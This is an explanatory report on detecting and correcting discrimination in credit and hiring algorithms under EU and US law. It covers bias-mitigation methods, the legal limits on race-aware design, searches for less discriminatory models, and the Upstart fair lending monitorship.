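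The processing must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but the Parliament and the Council both raised the threshold. The EU's data protection authorities had also called for strict necessity in January, according to the National Law Review. An organisation has to show that it could not detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. If a bank could find the bias using anonymous survey results, it could not collect each customer's ethnicity.

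The organisation must also meet these conditions:

- It limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality may see the data.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
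- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The bar on access by other parties could make independent audits harder, since an outside auditor might have to send the bank a test program and receive only the results. Deleting the data once the bank has corrected a model could make long-term monitoring harder, because the model can become biased again.

Article 4a is a permission, and it expressly creates no duty for deployers, or for providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under Article 10. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes Article 4a as a clearer route to testing recruitment, credit and insurance systems for discrimination. A deployer that chooses not to check whether its system disadvantages an ethnic minority does not breach Article 4a, although it may still lose a discrimination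 claim.

### Credit applications in the United States

American consumer credit law has long tried to prevent discrimination by limiting what lenders know about applicants. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, for which lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex, although applicants may decline to answer. Lenders may also ask to test their own compliance, provided they tell applicants that answering is optional and that the lender may not use the information against them.

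The ban may stop a loan officer from acting on an applicant's answer, but it does little to stop a learned model from picking up the same information from proxies. A car lender that has followed the general rule cannot directly check whether its model does this. It can estimate race and accept the errors described above, or run a voluntary test and create a record that a claimant might later seek. Lenders also have less reason to check because Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact.

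### The EEOC's plan to end workforce reports

Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50 have had to file an annual report, the EEO-1, with the EEOC. The form gives the number of men and women of each racial or ethnic group in ten job categories. On 21 July 2026 the agency voted 2–1 to propose abolishing it, along with similar reports from unions, schools, and state and local governments. The data typically cover more than 50 million employees (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026).

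The EEOC argues that the reports may be unconstitutional because they make employers classify workers by race without any allegation of discrimination. This argument is uncertain because the decisions the EEOC relies on mostly concern governments or employers that treated people differently because of race, and counting workers does not by itself give anyone an advantage.

The agency also fears that employers will see an imbalance and discriminate to correct it, or see none and wrongly assume that they have complied with the law. It cites a case in which an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that Novant Health had fired a white male executive because of his race or sex during a diversity drive. The case is evidence that such discrimination happens, but not that federal reports cause it. Former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel at the EEOC told Olson and Savage that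 there was little evidence that companies routinely used the data for quotas.

The EEOC's complaint about the categories has more substance. Its forms for state and local governments counted people with origins in Southeast Asia as white in 1973, while its 1978 form for private employers counted them as Asian or Pacific Islander. Data grouped this broadly cannot reveal that an employer favours Korean over Indian workers. These flaws are a reason to improve the categories or collect more detail, but they do not show that having no data would be better.

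Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, said the reports cost employers hundreds of millions of dollars. The agency puts its own cost for the EEO-1 at about $3.9 million a year. Most of that goes to contractors, whose fees would be less than 1% of the agency's planned 2027 budget.

Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the proposal, said the reports help the agency see whether a complaint is part of a wider pattern. Her example was Vallarta, a California supermarket chain that the EEOC alleges failed or refused to recruit, hire or promote people who were not Hispanic. Its reports showed that nearly all its employees were Hispanic. This example is a good answer to the charge that the data serve only minorities, because the data supported an investigation on behalf of non-Hispanic people. Greene (2026) adds in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*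 that without the reports, the public would know less about who holds top jobs.

The reports are of limited use for testing hiring software because they count employees, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them. They are useful for identifying employers that deserve a closer look. Without them, the EEOC could still demand records while investigating a charge, but people rejected by software often do not know enough to file one. The proposal would also end a requirement to record the race and sex of apprenticeship applicants, which could be used to calculate a selection rate.

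The comment period closed on 24 August, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026. Seyfarth pointed out that the existing regulation required employers to file by 30 September. But the EEOC had been expected to open its filing portal in May and did not, and Littler, a law firm that represents employers, thought it unclear whether the agency would cancel the reports for 2025. Another firm, Barnes & Thornburg, advised clients to keep preparing to file, and noted that California, Illinois and several other states have their own reporting rules.

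### Whether collection protects people or exposes them

The argument for collecting data on protected groups is that discrimination by software can often be seen only in aggregate results. In the *Bridges* case, deleting images protected the privacy of passers-by but also destroyed evidence that could have shown whether the software was biased.

Collecting data on protected groups is risky because the data can later be used for other purposes. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, officials used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews and deport them. In less extreme cases, a data breach could reveal someone's sexual orientation, or a manager could look up which employees have a disability. Promising to use the data only to fight discrimination gives limited protection, because a later government or owner may not keep the promise.

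This danger varies with the trait and the form of the data. Employers already know most workers' sex and age, so using them in a test reveals little. A file linking named borrowers to their religion is far more dangerous. The EEO-1 contains totals instead of names, and the law forbids the EEOC from publishing an individual company's form, so the risk to workers' privacy is fairly small. The EEOC mainly objects to what employers might do with the figures.

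For most systems, the organisation does not need to keep a permanent record of everyone's group membership. It could test the system on a sample of volunteers, or collect the data for a fixed period and have a separate team report only totals. Both methods reduce accuracy somewhat, especially for small groups, whose members also tend to have the most to fear from being identified.

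## Changing the system without unlawful treatment

A lender that finds a disparity can delete the protected characteristic or its proxies from the model's data, change how the model learns, or set a separate cut-off for each group. Legal risk generally rises as the lender uses group membership more directly, so separate cut-offs carry the most legal risk. However, they usually add the fewest bad loans for a given reduction in disparity.

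The table compares the options for the lender with 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. Each option keeps total approvals at 440. The lender currently approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 75%. The figures are invented to show how the methods tend to compare, and real results would depend on the data.

| Change | Approved from A | Approved from B | Impact ratio | Approved, and would not repay | Where the lender uses group data |
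|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model never receives group membership) | 300 | 140 | 0.70 | 44 | Nowhere |
| Drop one proxy | 282 | 158 | 0.84 | 53 | To choose the variable |
| Reweight the training data | 290 | 150 | 0.78 | 47 | In training |
| Add a constraint in training | 286 | 154 | 0.81 | 48 | In training |
| Separate cut-offs, ratio of at least 0.8 | 286 | 154 | 0.81 | 45 | In each decision |
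| Separate cut-offs, equal selection rates | 264 | 176 | 1.00 | 48 | In each decision |

### Dropping the characteristic

The simplest change is to delete the protected characteristic from the data and retrain the model. Two otherwise identical applicants then get the same score, so the lender treats nobody differently because of their group. For race, this is nearly compulsory in the United States, since scoring applicants by race is disparate treatment. But the lender's model has never used group membership as an input, and its impact ratio is still 0.70 because the data contains proxies for it. Some of these proxies, such as income, also help predict repayment.

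Deleting the characteristic can make a disparity larger. Suppose 100 applicants from each group have short credit histories, and 50 of those in group A would repay, compared with 80 in group B, perhaps because many in group B are recent immigrants who managed their debts well abroad. A model that used each applicant's group would estimate a 50% chance of repayment for those in A and 80% for those in B, and the lender would approve only the 100 from B. Without that information, the model estimates 65% for everyone, and the lender refuses all 200, including the 100 from B it would otherwise have approved.

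The lender could not lawfully solve this by putting ethnicity back into the score. It could instead look for the missing information, such as foreign credit records or a history of paying rent. This information would also help it find the 50 people in group A who would repay.

### Dropping proxies

To choose which proxies to drop, an analyst can measure how well each variable predicts group membership and how much it adds to the prediction of repayment. The best ones to drop predict group membership well but add little to the prediction of repayment. The variable dropped in the example also helped predict repayment, so removing it adds nine bad loans. Sometimes dropping a variable achieves very little because the model relies more on another proxy. If the lender removes postcodes, for example, the model may rely more on the branch where each person applied.

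All applicants still face the same rule, so the legal risk is fairly low. However, the lender used group data to choose which variable to remove, and a refused applicant from group A could argue that it did so to favour group B. That argument is weaker if the variable barely predicted repayment, since the lender then had little reason to keep it.

Adding a variable to favour group B is riskier because the official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also covers proxies meant to give a group an advantage.

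### Reweighting the training data

A designer can leave the variables alone and make some past cases count more than others. A common formula is

**weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) / share of cases with both**

Suppose the lender's past borrowers had the same mix as its applicants. Of every 1,000 borrowers, 600 were in group A and 400 in group B. In group A 360 repaid, and in group B 200 did, so 56% repaid overall. A borrower from B who repaid gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.56 / 0.2 = 1.12, and one who defaulted gets 0.88. In group A, the weights are 0.93 for those who repaid and 1.10 for those who defaulted. With these weights, the repayment rate in each group becomes 56%, so the model is less likely to give people lower scores for traits that are common in group B.

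The effect on accuracy depends on why the recorded repayment rates differed. If the records are accurate, the weights distort what the model learns about repayment, and defaults will probably rise. If the lender pursued late payers in group B more aggressively and so recorded more of them as defaulters, the weights may make the model more accurate.

The finished model does not use an applicant's group. But it gives some applicants from group A lower scores than they would otherwise have had, because the lender weighted past borrowers by group. Whether that counts as treating those applicants differently is part of a wider legal dispute.

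### Adding a fairness constraint

Training normally searches for the model with the smallest prediction error. A designer can add a penalty for disparity, so that the program minimises

**prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates**

When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect. The designer raises λ until the gap is small enough. The program needs data on each past borrower's group to calculate the gap, but the finished model scores applicants without using their group.

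In the example, the constrained model approves the same number from each group as separate cut-offs would, but makes three more bad loans. Group membership is not one of its inputs, so it can raise B's approvals only by giving more weight to traits that are common in B. Some people in A have those traits, and some in B do not. *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) demonstrates the problem with artificial hiring data in which women had less work experience and longer hair than men. A model trained to reduce the gap between the sexes, without sex as an input, favoured long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

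Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that critics exaggerate how much such constraints reduce accuracy because they measure it against flawed records. The data behind COMPAS record rearrests, not reoffending. A constrained model may therefore match the records less well but predict crime better. This is plausible but difficult to confirm because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. The argument is weaker for lenders, whose payment records are usually more dependable than arrest records.

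### Setting separate cut-offs

The lender could instead keep its model and set a different cut-off for each group. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.8 would move 14 approvals from group A to group B. Equalizing selection rates at 44% would move 36 approvals, and might require raising the cut-off to 84% for group A and lowering it to 66% for group B.

This adds few bad loans because the lender swaps only the applicants closest to the old cut-off. Suppose 29 of the 36 people in A who lose a loan would have repaid, and 25 of the 36 in B who gain one would. The lender then makes four more bad loans. If the lender's estimates are accurate, choosing the highest-scoring people within each group produces the most repayments for any given number of approvals from each.

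But the lender treats people differently because of their group. It refuses someone in A with an 80% chance of repaying and approves someone in B with a 70% chance. If the two applicants switched groups, the lender would approve the first and refuse the second. If the groups are racial, this is disparate treatment under US credit law.

### The ban on adjusting employment tests

US law specifically bans employers from using this method. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service used an aptitude test to refer jobseekers to employers, and converted each score to a percentile within the person's own racial or ethnic group. A Black applicant and a white applicant who had each outscored 60% of their own group received the same result, even if their raw scores differed. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a set of lecture notes from Portland State University, dates the first challenge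 to this practice to 1986. A National Academies committee later recommended continuing some form of score adjustment.

Since the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l)). The provision does not cover age or disability, and it has no exception for an employer trying to correct a disparity. An employer using software to score résumés could not lower the cut-off for women, even if the software underestimated how well they would perform.

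The statute does not define an employment-related test. Software that scores applicants serves much the same purpose as a test, so an employer should assume that the ban applies to it. It is less clear whether an employer "alters" results by using group data in training. The ordinary meaning of "alter" suggests that a result must already exist, which would leave training outside the ban.

Portland State University's notes also describe a reading under which an employer may consider group membership if doing so improves accuracy without increasing adverse impact. The statute contains no such exception, so an employer would be unwise to rely on that reading when scoring individuals.

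### What *Ricci* allows

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after it sees a disparity. In that case, New Haven had discarded its firefighter exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59.

The Supreme Court held that an employer may discriminate intentionally to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2009) explained that the disparity alone was not enough because it met only the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

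An employer that discards a shortlist because too few women are on it takes the same risk. It would need evidence, for example that the software had failed a validation study or that an equally good alternative was available.

The Court treated test design differently, saying that Title VII does not prevent an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to make the test fair to people of every race. New Haven's candidates had already studied for the exams, and some had earned a chance of promotion that the city took away. Nobody has a comparable claim when a model has not yet scored anyone. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo* (2013), a federal appeals court accepted a police department's switch to a new exam, although it disadvantaged a white officer who had done well on the old one, because the court saw the switch as a general overhaul of testing rather than a racial decision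 about particular people's results.

### The Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give weight to an applicant's race in admissions. The Court reasoned that the universities' programs had no measurable goal or end date, and that favoring some applicants disadvantaged others because places were limited.

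With approvals fixed at 440, the lender's separate cut-offs work in the same way. A real lender could make extra loans instead, and consumer advocates told the CFPB that credit is not zero-sum. The lender could reach an impact ratio of 0.8 by approving 20 more people from B without refusing any additional applicants. However, it would still refuse people in A whose scores would have qualified them for a loan in B.

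The ruling applies directly to public bodies, through the Constitution, and to organisations that receive federal money, through Title VI. It does not directly govern private employers or lenders without federal funding, but they are also banned from discriminating by race, and courts may apply the ruling's reasoning to them. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard when they sue for employment discrimination. A white applicant who loses a job because of a correction can therefore bring a claim on the same terms as anyone else.

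### Special purpose credit programmes

US lenders once used an exception in credit law to favour disadvantaged groups openly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a for-profit lender run a special purpose credit programme to meet "special social needs", under CFPB standards. A bank could limit a programme to Black or female borrowers if it had a written plan and those borrowers would otherwise probably be refused credit or offered worse terms.

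Since 21 July 2026, for-profit lenders have been barred from using race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of these programmes. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance. But Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that they need evidence that each borrower would, because of the shared characteristic, not get such credit without the programme. This requirement is nearly impossible to meet for religion, because a lender that would refuse people on that ground would be breaking the law.

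The CFPB argues that Congress meant these programmes for people who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit", and that 50 years of anti-discrimination law have changed the market. It found no evidence of any market where people could not get credit because of their race or sex. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) replies on behalf of groups suing the agency that applicants of colour are still refused mortgages more often than white applicants with similar finances. Both claims could be true, since a group can be refused more often without being excluded from a whole market.

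The legal question is how severe the need must be. The phrase about being denied credit comes from a congressional report, while the statute refers more broadly to social needs. The CFPB relied on legislative history here after giving it little weight when it removed disparate impact from the same regulation. But the statute expressly lets the agency set standards for these programmes, which strengthens its position on this point.

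The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the rule in October 2026. Law360 describes the suit as the second challenge to the rule in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Some banks had already reacted to the change in policy by closing their programmes for minority borrowers before regulators issued guidance against them in August, according to *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026).

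Some alternatives remain. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the law on programmes run by governments and non-profits has not changed, though government programmes must also satisfy the Constitution. For-profit lenders may direct loans to particular neighbourhoods or income levels if people of every race can apply and the criteria are not a pretext for choosing by race. They may also consider an older applicant's age in the applicant's favour.

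| Limit | Whom it binds | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 ban on score adjustment | Employers, employment agencies and unions | Adjusting test scores or cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin |
| *Ricci* | Public and private employers under Title VII | Intentional discrimination to avoid disparate-impact liability, without a strong basis in evidence |
| Harvard ruling | Public bodies and organisations that receive federal funds | Giving weight to an individual's race |
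| 2026 credit rule | For-profit lenders | Using race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of a special purpose credit programme |

### The dispute over race-aware design

None of these limits clearly settles whether a designer may use race to build a model that will not use it to score people. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that the first question is whether a particular design choice discriminates at all. Building a model involves many choices, and no applicant is entitled to the version a designer would have produced by ignoring race. Deborah Hellman similarly argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that using race to decide which other information to rely on is not always disparate treatment. For instance, a designer might find that short credit histories predict default in one group but not another.

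Two other works focus more on justifying race-aware methods if courts do treat them as racial classifications. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) concludes that both Title VII and the Constitution leave some room for such methods. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang's *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) draws on public contracting cases that allowed a government to favour a group to the extent that it had evidence of its own past discrimination.

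That justification has become harder to use. The Office of Legal Counsel, citing recent Supreme Court decisions, says race-based remedies must address specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination, and an impact ratio of 0.70 does not identify any. Supreme Court rulings from 1979 and 1987 that let employers adopt limited affirmative action plans still stand, although the Office suggests later cases have undermined them.

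The Office also maintains that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This position would affect many more design choices. The Office cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, which concerned decisions by government, and Justice Alito's dissent when the Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ* in 2024. In the latter case, a selective public high school in Virginia had dropped its admissions test and set aside places for top students from each local middle school. The proportion of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73% to 54%. An appeals court upheld the policy. The Supreme Court did not endorse that result by declining to hear the case, but a dissent is not law either, so the Office's position is better understood as a prediction about how the Court will rule.

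### A model trained with group data but run without it

Suppose the lender's groups are racial and it adopts the constrained model, which approves 286 people from A and 154 from B. Changing only an applicant's race would not change her score. On Kim's approach, this helps the lender, because everyone faces one rule and nobody had a right to the earlier model. On the Office's approach, the lender has probably discriminated, because the designer raised the penalty until group B's selection rate reached four-fifths of A's, and group A received 14 fewer loans as a result.

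Judging a model only by its inputs would excuse too much. A designer could award points for living in a certain neighbourhood only because most of its residents belong to group B, and the model would still contain no record of race. The hair-length experiment shows that training can produce a similar rule without anyone writing it.

The Office's principle, taken literally, would forbid too much. The Office accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing to adopt an equally effective practice that produces a smaller disparity. An employer that adopts such a practice to avoid liability makes a neutral change because of its racial effect. If that were also discrimination, the employer would break the law whichever choice it made. A narrower principle, covering only changes that sacrifice a legitimate business aim for racial balance, would avoid this.

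Under the Office's approach, whether a model is lawful also depends on the designer's reasons for choosing it. If another designer had found the same model while trying only to reduce defaults, it would be lawful. Discrimination law often depends on motive, so this distinction is not absurd, but it could discourage lenders from measuring disparities, for fear that the results might later suggest a racial purpose. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their compliance. The agency declined to add this to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

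The lender's legal position is stronger when it uses group data to find a mistake. Among applicants with short credit histories, comparing estimates with actual repayment would show that the model underestimates group B's repayment rate by 15 percentage points and overestimates group A's by the same amount. If adding rent payments makes the estimates more accurate for both groups, the lender has a business reason for the change regardless of its effect on the impact ratio. The lender would have more difficulty defending a decision to raise a penalty until the ratio reaches 0.8 while bad loans increase from 44 to 48. No reported American decision appears to have ruled on either kind of correction to a learned model.

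## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

At the third step of a US disparate-impact claim, the claimant can win by identifying another practice that meets the same need with less disparity. When the practice is a learned model, the alternative may be another model trained on the same data. Developers can train thousands of such models at low cost, so the parties are likely to argue about who should have searched for a less discriminatory one, how thorough the search should have been, and how closely the alternative's performance must match the original's.

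### Many models with the same accuracy

The lender's current model gets 792 of 1,000 applicants right. It approves 396 people who would repay and refuses 396 who would not. That leaves 208 mistakes, and another model could make the same number of mistakes about different people:

| | Current model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 300 (50%) | 282 (47%) |
| Approved from B | 140 (35%) | 158 (39.5%) |
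| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Approved, and would repay | 396 | 396 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 44 | 44 |
| Correct decisions | 792 | 792 |

Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises because training involves many choices that barely affect accuracy, such as which past borrowers go into the training sample and how the program fills in missing entries. Some methods also start from random numbers, so running the same program twice can produce models that approve different people.

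Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that an equally accurate model with less disparity almost always exists. They count two models as equally accurate if their results on test data differ by less than a margin that suits the context. Developers seldom find the less discriminatory model by accident, because they normally compare candidates only on performance. A search can reduce disparity less when the existing model is already very accurate, because it makes few mistakes that another model could distribute differently.

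### A duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude that the law should require businesses to search for less discriminatory alternatives. A claimant rarely has the data, money or expertise to train rival models, while a developer compares many candidates anyway and could record the disparity of each with little extra work. Black and colleagues would put this duty at the second step of a claim, so that a lender could not show that its model was necessary unless it had reasonably searched for alternatives. The claimant could still win at the third step by finding a model that the lender had missed.

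This duty has some precedent. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court instead described the claimant as the one who must show an alternative. Black and colleagues point out that *Albemarle* did not expressly reject the earlier approach, and that some later courts still considered alternatives when deciding whether a practice was necessary. But in 1991 Congress expressly placed the burden of demonstrating an alternative on the claimant in employment cases, so the duty Black and colleagues describe is better understood as a proposal than as settled law. European law is closer to what they want, because the defendant there must prove that its practice is necessary.

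Under their proposal, a firm would need processes for obtaining data on protected groups, measuring disparity before and after launch, searching for less discriminatory alternatives, and deciding when to adopt them. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. A larger disparity would justify a more expensive search. The firm could not cite money already spent on its current model as a reason to keep it.

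### How to search

1. **Fix the business need and its measure.** The lender needs to predict repayment, and could measure success by the share of applicants it gets right. It should set the largest drop in accuracy it will accept before it looks at any disparities. Every further requirement rules out more alternatives, so the lender should be ready to justify each one.
2. **Divide the data and retrain.** The lender sets aside one portion of its records for comparing models and another for a final check. It uses the rest to train models with different samples, random starting points, variables and settings.
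3. **Plot disparity against performance.** Each model becomes a point on a chart, with accuracy on one axis and the gap in approval rates on the other. The lender discards models that fall below its accuracy limit and those that another model beats on both measures.
4. **Choose a candidate.** This will usually be the model with the smallest remaining gap, but the lender must check other groups too. A model that narrows a racial gap might widen one by age, or predict repayment less accurately for women.
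5. **Confirm the result on unseen data.** The lender tests its candidate on the portion that played no part in training or selection.

The last step matters because the model that comes out best in a large search does so partly by chance. Suppose that 100 models all have a true gap of 15 points, and that chance shifts each measured gap independently with a standard deviation of one point. The smallest measured gap will then be about 12.5 points on average, although the model that produced it is no better than the others.

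Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple search of this kind. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, repeatedly drew 100 of them, and picked the one with the smallest gap on the comparison data. One task was to predict which people in US census records earned more than $50,000. On unseen data, the chosen decision trees had a gap 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average tree's. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap shrank by less than one point, but performance also improved. For logistic regression, the gap shrank by 1.7 points, but performance fell somewhat. On a smaller set of German credit records, which had little disparity to begin with, no search produced a statistically significant reduction. A simple search may therefore miss a better model even if one exists.

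In more than 60% of searches with random forests, a rejected model turned out to have a smaller gap on the unseen data than the chosen one. This complicates Black and colleagues' suggestion that a rejected model might be evidence that a firm knew of a better option. A firm that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later looks better, so a court should ask how the models compared when the firm made its choice.

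### Why the law still needs a standard of reasonableness

Suppose the law defined a less discriminatory alternative as any model that is at least as accurate on the lender's old records and has a smaller gap among its recent applicants. Laufer and colleagues show that a claimant could always produce one, provided that no two applicants are identical. The claimant's rule would approve everyone in the old records who repaid, refuse everyone who did not, and approve every recent applicant. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and leave no gap among recent applicants, so it would satisfy the definition, but it would be useless to the lender. More plausible models can have the same flaw, because a flexible enough model can memorise the data it learned from.

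Developers guard against overfitting by testing models on data held back from training. By trial there may be no such data left, because the claimant can use all the available records to build her alternative. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative as a model "reasonably projected" to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity. If the two models came from the same kind of training procedure, a court can usually compare their measured results. But if the claimant offers a complex neural network in place of a simple formula, the network may do better on old data only because it memorised more of it. Someone has to judge how each model would perform on new applicants, based on how much data there is and how complex each model is.

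The court must also decide which data to use. Suppose two models looked equally good before launch, the lender picked one, and data from later applicants showed that the other had a smaller gap. The lender could not have known this when it chose, so the earlier data are a fairer basis for judging its past conduct, but the combined data are a better guide to which model it should use from now on.

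A difference in repayment rates between groups rules out an alternative only at very high levels of accuracy, though lenders sometimes cite it as proof that none can exist. Under the earlier assumption that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, a lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve 360 people from A and 200 from B, and earn 560 units. The least costly way to equalise the selection rates would be to refuse 60 creditworthy people in A, leaving 500 units. So for any model that earns 500 units or less, including the lender's current model, which earns 132, some rule with equal selection rates earns at least as much.

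Laufer and colleagues prove this in general. They measure a model's usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight given to false positives. A rule with no gap can match any model whose U is at or below

**U\* = 1 − min(n<sub>1</sub>/n<sub>+</sub>, λn<sub>2</sub>/n<sub>−</sub>) × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)**

Here n<sub>1</sub> and n<sub>2</sub> are the sizes of the two groups, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are their base rates (with p<sub>1</sub> the higher), and n<sub>+</sub> and n<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of people who would and would not repay. For the lender, U\* is 0.89 and the current model scores 0.24. The theorem covers every possible way of choosing applicants, including ways that would require knowing in advance who would repay. It therefore shows that an alternative can exist, but not that the lender could build one.

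Finding the least discriminatory rule is also computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But they show that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the best rule. If the law required an alternative to be significantly better, a firm that close would be safe. A real firm has only a sample of applicants, so it faces the statistical problems as well.

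### When to stop

A firm could go on retraining models for ever, and critics of a duty to search have complained that nobody has said how much is enough. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose a stopping rule. The firm first decides how small an expected reduction in the gap would no longer justify the cost of training one more model. After each model, it calculates an upper limit on that expected reduction:

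**expected reduction ≤ G × P**

G is the smallest gap found so far. P is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat it. The next model cannot improve on the best by more than G, because the gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2,

**P = 1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]<sup>−1/(t − 1)</sup>**

where δ is the risk of error that the firm accepts, such as 5%. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the expected reduction is at most 0.73 points after 101 models and about 0.1 points after 1,001. A firm that considered 0.1 points too little to justify another model could stop there and show a court its calculation.

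The limit is cautious because the formula has to allow for an unlucky run of early models and hold whenever the firm chooses to stop. Before anyone looks at the results, the chance that the 102nd model will be the best so far is only about 1%, whereas P is 7%.

It also depends on several assumptions. The firm must fix its training procedure in advance and draw models from it independently, so it cannot use early results to guide later attempts. Every model it counts must meet the business need. Because the firm measures gaps on limited data, chance can make the model it selects look less discriminatory than it is. Hays and colleagues assume that this error is at least as large for models selected later in the search as for those selected earlier. Otherwise the real improvement could be larger than the measured one.

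They tested the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages, training about four million models. The gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20% from one model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. The rule typically required training tens more models than necessary, and sometimes many more. The extra models were cheap in these experiments because each cost a small fraction of a cent to train.

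A large lender might get different results, because it may have millions of records, while Hays and colleagues used samples of 3,000. Models trained on more data tend to vary less and cost more to train. The calculation also covers only the procedure the firm chose. A firm that varied only the random starting point could soon show that further attempts were pointless, even if removing one variable would have halved the gap. A court should therefore look at what the firm varied before it considers how many models the firm trained.

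### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a real search concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. Its model considered applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of education data could make borrowers from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges pay more than similar borrowers from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model.

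Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that gave minority-serving colleges the same average as others.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate, the monitor's threshold for starting a search for a less discriminatory alternative. In early 2022 Hispanic and female applicants also had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but not by enough to cross the threshold. The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a close proxy for race, but its method could not detect proxies the model might create by combining variables.

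The monitor then tried many combinations of variables and settings. Upstart judged its models by an error score that covered both defaults and early repayments, with lower scores being better. The score varied with the data used for testing, and the monitor estimated that its average had a standard error of 10 points. If an alternative's average score was no more than 10 points worse than the current model's, the monitor presumed that it would meet Upstart's needs. Two candidates received most of the attention:

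| Compared with the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2. It rejected Model 4 for falling outside the 10-point range, though Model 4 would have fallen within a 95% range of 20 points. The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor had evidence that the model overestimated defaults. Model 2 did as well as the current model at predicting defaults alone.

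Another experiment suggested that small differences in the error score might not last. The monitor trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The less discriminatory one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This evidence is helpful but imperfect, because the monitor chose which variables to remove using data that included the later loans.

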